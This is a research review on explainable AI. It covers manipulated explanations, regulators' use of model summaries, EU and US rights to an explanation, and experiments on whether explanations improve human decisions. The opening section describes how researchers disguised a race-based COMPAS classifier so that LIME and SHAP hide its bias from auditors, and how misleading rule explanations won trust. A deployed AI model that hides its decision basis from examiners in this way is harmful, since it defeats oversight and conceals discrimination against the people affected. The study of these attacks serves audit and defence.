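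In one test, the underlying model classified the defendants in the COMPAS data by race alone. After the researchers disguised it, LIME ranked a meaningless feature first for every defendant in the test set. The disguise worked less well against SHAP. Race no longer ranked first for 84% of defendants, and the model disguised for SHAP reproduced only 91% of the original decisions, whereas the one disguised for LIME reproduced all of them. The shares SHAP assigns to features have to add up to the full difference in score, which tends to spread them over several features and makes it harder to hide one completely.

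The disguise works against an examiner who runs a standard explanation method and looks only at its output. An examiner who compared the model's decisions for real black and white defendants would detect it, because the model still makes those decisions by race. Researchers have also tried to repair the explanation methods, for example in *SHLIME* (2025).

### What law students trusted

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether a misleading explanation changes what people think of a model. They recruited 47 law students with some knowledge of bail decisions and asked them which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use and which it should ignore. The students clearly chose race and gender as facts to ignore, and they most wanted a model to consider earlier jail time and failures to appear in court.

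The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and leaving out jail and missed court dates. One of its rules classed a black man as risky if he didn't pay rent. They also produced three explanations of the model as sets of if-then rules, which matched the model's output for 97% to 99% of defendants. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

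| What the student saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 70% |
| Explanation with jail and missed court dates only | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The jump from 10% to 70% is less likely to be, and the students' written reasons confirm that they were mostly checking for race and gender. The researchers had warned all of them beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

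The misleading rules could match the model so closely because other facts about a defendant can correlate with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the match can be perfect if two features always have the same value, since a rule about one then gives the same outputs as a rule about the other. They call this agreement between outputs "fidelity", but an explanation with high fidelity can still misstate which features the model uses.

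Six other students could choose which explanations to see, such as how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. Six people can't establish much, but the result makes sense, because a provider has less control over what gets explained when the recipient picks the question.

### Opponents and colleagues

Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations fail when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests, and call them "either trivial or harmful" in that setting. They argue that people want an explanation so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and that all of these require the explanation to be true. But a complicated model has no single true reason for its output, so many explanations are defensible, and the provider will choose one that serves its own interests. An outside examiner with access to the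 model could check the explanation, but she could also test the model directly and wouldn't need the explanation.

A bank and a rejected applicant have a real conflict of interest if she suspects discrimination. The conflict is weaker if the model refused her because of a debt she paid off years ago, since the bank wants customers who repay and would also gain from finding the mistake. Bordt and colleagues argue that people come to trust an expert's explanations over a long series of them, in which the expert would suffer for giving a false one. But the applicant probably deals with the bank only once, and it has already turned her away, so it has little to lose by giving her a false explanation.

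The premise about truth supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. A model may have no single true reason for an output, but a counterfactual is either true or false, and a bank that puts one in writing has made a claim that a court could check. The bank can still choose which of many true counterfactuals to send the applicant, and it is unlikely to choose one about her postcode. She may therefore get something useful for her next application but no evidence of discrimination.

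The last step is that anyone able to check an explanation can do without it. This is true of a regulator who can send test cases to the model, but not of the applicant, who has only the explanation. Her best chance may be to pool decisions and explanations with others in the same position, an option Bordt and colleagues mention. This would give the group a limited version of the regulator's access.

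The conflict of interest mostly disappears between a hospital and its own doctors. Both want the patient to recover, and they work together every day, so a doctor who notices that the software has given a misleading explanation will tell her colleagues. The hospital also has no reason to stop her from trying a second explanation method. But the ambiguity remains, because LIME and SHAP give different explanations of the same case even when nobody wants to deceive. An explanation also can't go beyond the data. In an example from Bordt and colleagues, a model attributes a disease to the patient's age, when the real cause is a smoking habit that nobody recorded.

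The company that sold the hospital the software has its own interests too. It wants the contract renewed and may have a deal with the maker of antibiotic A. In relation to that company, the doctor is in much the same position as the rejected applicant.

### A regulator who can read only a summary

If an examiner should test the model herself, she has to decide what to look at. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess studied this choice in *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), using principal-agent theory. The agent is a lender that builds a credit-scoring model from hundreds of variables. The principal is a regulator whose goals differ slightly from the lender's. For example, she may want smaller differences between ethnic groups. She can't take in the whole model, so she sees only a summary of it, the coefficients from a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables. She announces which coefficients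 she will accept, and the lender then builds the model it likes best within that limit.

Let f(x) be the score the lender would prefer for an applicant with features x, and let x_S be the few features in the summary. The lender ends up using

x_S · β + r(x),

where the regulator has set the coefficients β, and r(x) is the part of f(x) that the summary doesn't capture. She controls the part she can see, and the lender controls the rest.

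In one of their examples, a company lets a manager score job applicants by whether they have a degree and whether they have gaps in their CVs. If half of the applicants have a degree, 30% have gaps, and both affect the score equally, the degree accounts for more of the variance in scores than the gaps do, in the ratio of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A summary designed to describe the model as fully as possible would therefore report the effect of a degree. But if women have more gaps in their CVs, and the company wants to be sure the scores don't put them at a disadvantage, it needs to see the effect of the gaps.

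Blattner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the regulator and the lender want different scores for the same people, the best summary uses the variables that best predict the difference between those scores. When the regulator is worried about differences between groups, these are the variables that best predict group membership, even if they predict repayment poorly. Most explanation methods are designed to capture as much of the model's overall behaviour as possible, so a regulator who relies on them may use her few coefficients on matters on which she and the lender agree.

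Another theorem bears on Rudin's proposal to allow only models that people can read. Let f_P be the regulator's ideal score. She should allow a complex model and check a summary of it if

min E[(f − f_P − x_S · β)²] < min E[(f_P − x_S · β)²],

where each side uses the coefficients β that make it smallest. The left side measures how badly a few variables capture the disagreement between her and the lender. The right side measures how badly a simple model captures what she wants. So she should insist on a simple model only if the disagreement is harder to summarise than her own ideal score, which would usually mean that it is very large or that the loss from simplicity is small.

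They tested this on about 300,000 US credit files, each with 518 variables, using a summary of only five. The lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The gap in the table is the difference in approval rates between majority and minority applicants.

| The lender's model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, without limits | 4.5 | 0.093 |
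| Complex, with a general summary | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Complex, with a summary aimed at group differences | about 0 | 0.103 |
| Simple, with five variables | 1.8 | 0.110 |

Both regulated complex models had smaller gaps and smaller errors than the simple one. This is weaker evidence against Rudin's argument than it looks, because a linear formula with five variables is about the crudest readable model possible. A careful search might have found a readable model that performed much closer to the complex ones.

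The theory also assumes that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does and knows exactly which scores she would prefer. Few real regulators come close to that, but the theory does deal with both kinds of manipulation. The lender can't select a flattering explanation, because the regulator chooses the variables. A disguise like the one Slack and colleagues built wouldn't help the lender, because the summary describes the model's scores for real applicants, not artificial variants.

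### Legal rights to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to the person a decision is about, which in the hospital means the patient, not the doctor. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may use them only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. The person can then demand that a human step in, and can contest the decision. Article 22 does not address any of the doctor's four questions (how the system works, why it gave this output, how likely it is to be right here, and whose interests it serves). The word "explanation" occurs only in the preamble, in Recital 71, which Bordt and colleagues note is less binding than the articles.

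Article 15 is more useful here because it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and to an account of their significance and likely consequences. Scholars argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, with reasons for a particular decision, or only to a general description of the system.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer a poor credit rating. When the customer asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet withheld information that it regarded as a trade secret. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The company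 does not have to disclose the algorithm, and a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation because the customer couldn't follow it. The Court thought it might be enough to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result.

After this ruling, Article 15 covers the first question in outline and the second for the person's own case. The words "actually applied" also require a faithful explanation, since a plausible account of how such systems usually work would not satisfy them. But the Court's suggestion about different data describes a counterfactual explanation, and a company that follows it can still choose which of many true counterfactuals to give.

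The ruling on trade secrets may matter more for that problem. A company that claims a trade secret now has to show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person gets to see, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. An authority with the full information is much better placed than a customer to notice what a company has left out. The Court also found that an Austrian statute that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret was incompatible with EU law, according to the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen.

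The GDPR's strongest rights apply only to decisions made by a machine alone. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation that used the system owes them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These explanations answer the second question for the decision as a whole, but not necessarily for the model's output. For example, if a loan officer overrode the model, the main elements would include her reasons.

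Article 86 appears to be in force as of December 2026. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date from which it would apply. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed much of the Act. The main rules for Annex III systems, which are in Chapter III, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and provisions that the Omnibus did not postpone kept the original date. However, the Omnibus also postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. A lender could argue that no system falls under Article 86 until those rules apply, and courts may have to decide whether that is right.

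The doctor's patient probably gains nothing from Article 86, because software that recommends drugs would normally be high-risk as a medical device, not under Annex III. For such products, Article 13 requires the provider to make the output interpretable to the deployer and to supply instructions that include the system's accuracy and limits. The hospital would get this information from 2 August 2028. It would answer the first question and give an average for the third, but it would not reveal a deal with the maker of antibiotic A.

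Knowing an AI system's average accuracy can help users. In an experimental market that Erlei and colleagues ran, people who saw this figure for each system became good at avoiding bad systems, although it left out part of what made a system good. People who saw all the information about quality also avoided bad systems, but they delegated only about 58% of their predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and did around 20% worse than if they had delegated all of them.

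In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, long before they used learned models. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. The stated reasons answer only the second question, and in little detail. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough.

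The commentary also lets the lender name either the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or those on which she fell furthest below people who only just passed. This is a choice of reference data, like the choice between all postcodes and her own. Two lenders using the same model could therefore give the same applicant different reasons and both comply with the law.

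## Whether explanations improved decisions: experiments from 2018 to 2026

Legal duties to explain are based on the assumption that people decide better with an explanation than without one. Since 2018 researchers have tested this assumption many times. Typically, one group gets an AI system's advice on a series of cases, and another gets the same advice with explanations. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count correct decisions, whereas many earlier experiments on expert systems counted only how often people accepted the advice.

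Most studies also ask people how much they trust the system, but the answers only roughly predict behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's stated readiness to rely on a system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its recommendations (a correlation of 0.425).

### Switching to right advice and resisting wrong advice

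Accuracy can rise while over-reliance gets worse. To separate the two, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023, in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. The user first decides alone, then sees the advice and decides again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in words are:

- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases in which the user was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
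- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases in which she was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

Suppose a group of doctors uses the antibiotic software. In 40 cases they first choose the wrong drug and the software recommends the right one. They switch in 28 of these, so their relative AI reliance is 70%. In another 15 cases they first choose the right drug and the software recommends a wrong one. They keep their choice in 9 of these, so their relative self-reliance is 60%. When the hospital turns on explanations, their relative AI reliance rises to 85% (34 of 40), but their relative self-reliance falls to 40% (6 of 15).

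With explanations, the doctors get 40 of these 55 cases right instead of 37, which would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy. But they also abandon a correct decision because of bad advice in 9 cases instead of 6. Doctors who always followed the software's advice would also have got 40 right, so the explanations improved accuracy no more than ordering the doctors to follow the advice would have.

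The gain also depends on the software being right more often than the doctors when they disagree. If the software were right in 15 disagreements and the doctors in 40, the same change in the two rates would lead the doctors to make about six fewer correct decisions.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a trade-off in explanations that included examples. People who saw these explanations switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only which features had mattered, by 0.3% to 32.9%. But they resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation, by 1.0% to 24.6%. Because these ranges are so wide, the study is much stronger evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

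Neither rate covers cases in which the user and the system make the same mistake. An explanation might be especially valuable in those cases if it made a doctor doubt a choice that the software had just confirmed. The measures also require people to make an initial decision before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. But a doctor on a busy ward may see the recommendation before she has formed her own view.

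### A readable model and an odd flat

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, 2018) starts from the problem that researchers cannot vary or measure interpretability directly. They can only vary things that might affect it, such as how many inputs a model has and whether people can see its workings, and then measure what people do.

In a series of experiments, about 3,800 participants estimated the prices of flats in New York City with the help of a simple linear model. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat. Some participants saw how much weight it gave to each fact, and others saw only its prediction. The versions behaved identically, so any difference between the groups had to come from what they saw on the screen.

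Participants who saw the workings of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions, so they had understood it, but they did not follow it more closely than other participants did when that would have improved their estimates. The researchers also included unusual flats on which the model was badly wrong, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the workings corrected these mistakes less than those who could not, and the researchers suspected that information overload was the reason.

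The participants were looking at the model itself, so no post hoc explanation could be more faithful. An explanation can therefore be true and understandable and still make decisions worse, in this case exactly when people needed to overrule the system. This poses a difficulty for Rudin's argument for readable models, though she had in mind professionals who know their field and can study a model at length, while these participants were pricing flats online.

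### More agreement with right and wrong advice

If a system is far more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it will raise their accuracy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by using AI systems about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct the other. About 1,600 people recruited online either judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the system's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that counted towards the answer.

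People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to this gain. They made people more likely to accept the system's answer, which helped when the answer was right and did harm when it was wrong. Researchers who compared explained advice only with no advice would have found an improvement, and might have credited it to the explanations.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations slightly increased appropriate reliance on a system that combined several kinds of data. The gain was 2.1 percentage points when the system gave a single verdict and 3.8 points when it broke its advice down by kind of data. But people overruled wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, the gain is not evidence that people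 had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

### Clinicians and a biased system

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested how systematically wrong AI advice affects clinicians' diagnoses. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They had no AI advice on some cases, advice from an ordinary model on others, and advice from a deliberately biased model on the rest. One biased model diagnosed pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

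About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, a form of saliency map. When the model was biased, the map highlighted areas unrelated to the disease. In principle, this could have alerted the clinicians to the bias.

| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

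The changes are from a baseline accuracy of 73.0% without AI. The benefit of heat maps with the biased model was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a small harm to an improvement of about 7 points. Even a 7-point improvement would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate with the biased model than without AI.

Participants in Ribeiro and colleagues' study had easily noticed the snow behind the wolves, but the researchers had asked them whether they trusted the classifier, so they were looking for faults. The clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient, and most of them did not read X-rays for a living. A coloured patch in the wrong part of the chest was a much less obvious sign of a fault to them.

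### Counting dots with a flawed algorithm

Even an explanation that reveals a system's flaw may not improve decisions. In *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) showed people images with 942 to 3,084 dots and gave them 60 seconds, too little time to count. In each of 16 rounds, participants guessed the number, saw an algorithm's estimate and guessed again. They earned more for closer guesses.

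The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas of the image and scaled the result up. These areas were always at the edges, and the dots were denser near the centre, so its estimates were much too low. One group got only the estimates. A second group also saw the three areas marked on each image and read how the algorithm used them. Nobody told this group that the estimates were too low, but they had enough information to work it out. A third group learned the correct number after each round, and a fourth got both the explanation and the correct answers.

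The researchers measured errors on a logarithmic scale, and this report converts them back to factors. A factor of 2 means that a typical second guess was double or half the correct number.

| What people got besides the estimate | Distance from the estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | factor of 1.5 | factor of 2.5 |
| Explanation | factor of 2.3 | factor of 3.5 |
| Correct answers | factor of 2.0 | factor of 1.6 |
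| Both | factor of 2.6 | factor of 2.2 |

The explanation made people follow the algorithm less, which suggests that they noticed its bias. Yet their guesses got worse, probably because they had nothing better to replace the estimate with. In the first round, the true number was about 1,600, the algorithm's estimate was about 600 and the typical first guess was about 400, so someone who rejected the estimate as too low could easily end up with an even lower guess. People could have treated the estimate as a minimum and guessed higher, but the researchers saw no sign that they did.

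Biermann and colleagues had 1,565 participants in all. In the 2022 version, which covers only the 1,263 in these four groups, they state flatly that explanation hurts performance. In the 2025 version, they say that it does not improve performance and possibly hurts it. They softened the claim because 6.4% of second guesses were below 100, which is absurd for these images, and such guesses were more common among people who saw the explanation. Without those guesses, the harm is much smaller, though still just significant (p = 0.047). The caution is reasonable, but if the explanation confused or annoyed some people into giving absurd answers, that is also an effect of the explanation.

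The main result in the 2022 version was that algorithmic advice is a credence good, since people who got only the estimates kept moving towards them for 16 rounds. The 2025 version has this argument in an appendix, with the warning that it depends heavily on the task. It also adds a fifth group of 302 people, who got both the explanation and the correct answers. In half of their rounds the dots were spread evenly, which made the algorithm accurate, and they followed it more closely in those rounds. So people can learn when a flawed system is worth following, although the experiment can't show whether they learned it from the explanation or from the answers.

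It is also unclear what the third group learned. Someone who knows that the last image had 1,500 dots can judge whether the next one has more or fewer, and may do well without understanding the algorithm. Biermann and colleagues point out that the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act discussed training and explanation as aids to human oversight but did not mention feedback. But feedback is hard to provide in many of the places where it would matter. For example, a doctor who prescribes antibiotic A does not find out what antibiotic B would have done.

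### Where explanations helped

The clearest positive result comes from experiments with professionals doing their own jobs. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner and colleagues had 48 electronics factory workers each check 200 product images for defects, and 113 radiologists each check 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. All participants saw an AI system's assessment of each image, and about half also saw a heat map of where the system had found signs of a defect or lesion.

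The researchers scored people by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items they caught and the share of sound items they passed. Heat maps raised this score by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers and 4.7 points among the radiologists. These effects are large for this literature, and the test was demanding because it compared advice with heat maps to the same advice alone.

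Jabbour and colleagues also used heat maps on chest X-rays, with far less benefit, probably because the maps were less useful for checking the system's answer. A worker can look at a highlighted solder joint and decide whether it is defective, and if it looks fine, she has good reason to overrule the system. When the map highlights a patch of lung, a clinician still has to decide whether it means pneumonia or heart failure, and the map doesn't help with that. Senoner and colleagues' participants were also experts at the exact task they were given.

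A heat map that pointed to the defect would help the inspector even if it were unfaithful, meaning that the model had relied on something else in the image. One could describe the map as more detailed advice ("there is a defect, and it is here") rather than an explanation of the system. It would be just as useful, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether people gain from understanding how a model works.

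Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, found that one of four styles of explanation, counterfactuals, raised people's overall accuracy, although people found it harder to understand. Their 288 participants each accepted or rejected eight loan requests. Some had no AI, some had a prediction without an explanation, and the others had a prediction with one of the four styles: similar examples, important features, rules or counterfactuals. Feature-based explanations, the style researchers have studied most, did not raise overall accuracy.

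A counterfactual may have helped by showing how close an applicant was to the dividing line. The increase in reliance came when the system was right, but with about 48 people per group making eight decisions each, the experiment could easily have missed an increase in over-reliance. People also relied on the system more when it showed high confidence, and showing confidence is a simpler way to get the same effect.

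Explanations can also teach. Kenny and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol, then faced new cases without help. Those who had trained with counterfactual explanations got 63.6% right, compared with 61.4% for those given causal explanations and 59.0% for a control group. The "system" was a standard formula, so participants did not have to decide whether to overrule it. An explanation that improves a person's own judgement also avoids the problem of reliance, because the person no longer needs the advice.

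### What the pooled results show

Schemmer and colleagues combined many experiments in a 2022 meta-analysis and found that people with explained AI advice did better than people without AI, but no better than people who saw only the AI's predictions.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It contains 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. There are more effect sizes than experiments because an experiment with several groups or several measures of performance yields several effect sizes. Other researchers sometimes misreport the size of the analysis. Guo and colleagues, for example, call it a meta-analysis of 370 studies.

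The effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone. Explanations made almost no difference to either figure:

| Comparison | With explanations (142 effect sizes) | Without (228 effect sizes) |
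|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.25 | −0.21 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to put less emphasis on explanations. Their result is a good reason to stop assuming that explanations help in general, but it is weaker evidence about particular kinds of explanation. The two columns contain different tasks and different people, and one would expect an average near zero if heat maps helped inspectors and a visible formula hindered people pricing flats. The results varied a great deal, and Vaccaro and colleagues think explanations may work differently with different types of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

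People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One experiment used the same interface for two tasks on which the AI was right 73% of the time. People who could spot fake hotel reviews 55% of the time reached 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own accuracy, while people who could identify birds 81% of the time reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI, which would fit the success of the inspectors and radiologists.

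In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, such as language models. They used AI agents to find and code the experiments, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better than people working alone (by an effect size of 0.53), but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (by 0.35). This time, however, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

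A result that strong is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the researchers tested several such factors without correcting for their number. But experiments with explanations may also differ from those without in their tasks or participants, and the researchers describe the finding as exploratory and not causal. The comparison is with people who had no AI, so it can't separate better judgement from greater agreement with the AI. In decision tasks, the AI alone did considerably better than people, so an explanation that only made people agree with it more would have raised their scores.

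## Why people accept explanations without checking, and what makes them check

People often accept wrong advice even when the explanation beside it could help them notice the mistake. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspect that most users never examine the explanation. They start from the psychological theory that people make most decisions by quick rules of thumb because careful analysis takes effort. On this view, users act on a general impression of the system's competence, and an explanation can improve that impression just by being there.

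In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) cite an experiment in which explanations containing no information raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones did. This fits the view that people accept explanations without checking them. But Vasconcelos and colleagues think over-reliance is partly a choice, and that people will check an explanation if doing so is worth the effort.

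### What checking costs

In this account, a user can do a task herself, check the system's answer, or accept the answer without checking. She does the task or checks the answer if being right matters enough to her to justify the time and effort.

A simplified calculation shows when an explanation should make a difference. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time, solving a task takes effort s, and checking the explanation takes effort v. Without an explanation, the user can catch mistakes only by solving every task, which takes effort s each time. With one, she checks every answer and solves only the 20% of tasks that the system got wrong, so her average effort is v + 0.2s. The explanation therefore saves effort only if v is less than 0.8s. If reading the explanation is as hard as doing the task, she has no more reason to check the answer than before. An explanation also changes little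 if the task is so easy that she would have solved it anyway.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think most earlier experiments used these kinds of tasks, where explanations were unlikely to help. For example, reading an AI's argument about a comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage itself.

They tested the account with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to find the one connected to the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw its path to the exit, either highlighted on the maze or written as directions ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

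The table shows how much each change reduced over-reliance. The figures are on the statistical model's scale, not in percentage points. The evidence for a reduction is clear where the interval lies entirely above zero.

| Change | Size of maze | Reduction in over-reliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of answer only | 10 × 10 | 0.2 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| Highlighted path instead of answer only | 25 × 25 | 0.9 | −0.3 to 2.1 |
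| Highlighted path instead of answer only | 50 × 50 | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | 25 × 25 | 1.6 | 0.6 to 2.8 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | 50 × 50 | 1.6 | 0.7 to 2.6 |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct maze | 50 × 50 | 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.5 |

The highlighted path clearly helped only in the largest mazes, where it saved the most work. It also made people more accurate there, so they were not just rejecting more of the AI's advice. Written directions contained the same information as the highlighted path but did no better than the bare answer in mazes of any size. They also did no worse, which counts against the idea that any explanation makes people trust a system more.

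The effect of the bonus also fits this account. If checking raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to nearly 100%, it earns a participant about 0.2 cents more per maze at the low bonus and 10 cents more at the high one. In another experiment, people could give up part of their pay to get a highlighted path. They gave up more for it in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for it than for written directions.

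In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But the researchers could colour the path because they knew where the AI had gone wrong. A real system that could detect the same mistake could rule out that exit instead of recommending it.

Medicine differs from solving mazes because a doctor with a few minutes per patient has little time to check anything. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study of clinicians who had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. They could read that disclosure once and apply it to every patient.

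### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the system's answer. For example, finding a way through a large maze may take a long search, but anyone can follow a highlighted path and see whether it hits a wall. The paper compares the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

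A list of feature weights does not offer this kind of check. Suppose a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and the screen shows that his age and earlier arrests counted most. The prediction can be wrong even if a judge finds both reasons sensible. If the reasons look odd, the prediction may still be right, and the judge has to work out the answer from scratch.

Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let people verify an answer. Fok and Weld give two examples that both highlight text. In one, a system asked where Einstein was born highlights a sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm, which is enough to confirm the answer. In the other, a system calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The user would have to read the whole review to find this out, and by then she wouldn't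 need the system.

Checkable explanations can make even a poor system useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that classifies images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always let the user tell whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone can accept the AI's right answers and classify the other images herself, which raises her accuracy to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

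The evidence comes from 29 earlier results, sorted by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, people working with the AI outperformed both in only three, and in those three, so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

This split is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The later experiment in which heat maps helped factory workers is a fairer test, and it fits the argument because the workers could check the highlighted spots themselves.

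For many important decisions, no quick check exists. No explanation can prove that a borrower will repay, because that depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. Two applicants with identical files may get the same prediction, yet one repays and the other defaults. Under the usual measures of reliance, following the advice would then be appropriate for one applicant and over-reliance for the other. Fok and Weld would instead judge a user by whether she chose the judgment more likely to be right, her own or the AI's.

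The doctor choosing an antibiotic is somewhere in between. If the software names a kidney test as its reason for choosing antibiotic A, she can look up the result and check that it is recent and belongs to this patient. That rules out some mistakes, but it can't confirm that A is the better drug.

The claim that explanations help only through verification is probably too strong. Some may help by giving users a sense of how likely the system is to be right, as the counterfactuals for loan requests may have done. Fok and Weld could reply that a confidence score did as well as the explanations in the three results above.

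They also conclude that an explanation's faithfulness matters little for a single decision, although faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do. In the maze experiments, for example, the AI was simulated, so the highlighted path did not describe any model's reasoning, but people could still test it.

### When people read explanations and decide worse

Effort alone can't explain why people accept explanations without checking, because people sometimes pay attention to explanations and make worse decisions as a result. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) had 607 laypeople play an investment game. In each round, a player could keep 10 units of money or lend them to a stranger, who would either pay back 20 or keep everything. Players saw ten facts about the borrower, including scores for competitiveness, patience and agreeableness. They first made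 ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's prediction, and then the first ten again without help. Half of the players also saw LIME explanations of the predictions.

According to these explanations, competitive borrowers were less likely to repay, patient ones were more likely to, and agreeableness hardly mattered. Players already tended to believe the first two points, and the explanations led them to give both traits more weight, even after the AI was gone. At the start, they had relied most on agreeableness. They gave it less weight while the explanations were on the screen, then returned to their old habit. Players who saw only predictions made no lasting change to their approach.

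Players with explanations made the more profitable choice in 57.5% of rounds, compared with 63.1% for players who saw only predictions. The gap remained when both groups went back to deciding alone (56.5% and 62.7%). Most of the gap came from decisions about highly competitive borrowers who the AI predicted would repay. Players with explanations overruled this prediction 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for players without them. The prediction already took competitiveness into account, so a player who then held it against the borrower counted it twice.

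This is under-reliance, the opposite of what explanations did in many other experiments. An earlier version of the paper, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz's *Expl(AI)ned* (2021), reports that players overrode explained predictions more often (27.8%) than unexplained ones (22.6%). This contradicts one sentence in that version, which states that explanations made people more likely to rubber-stamp predictions.

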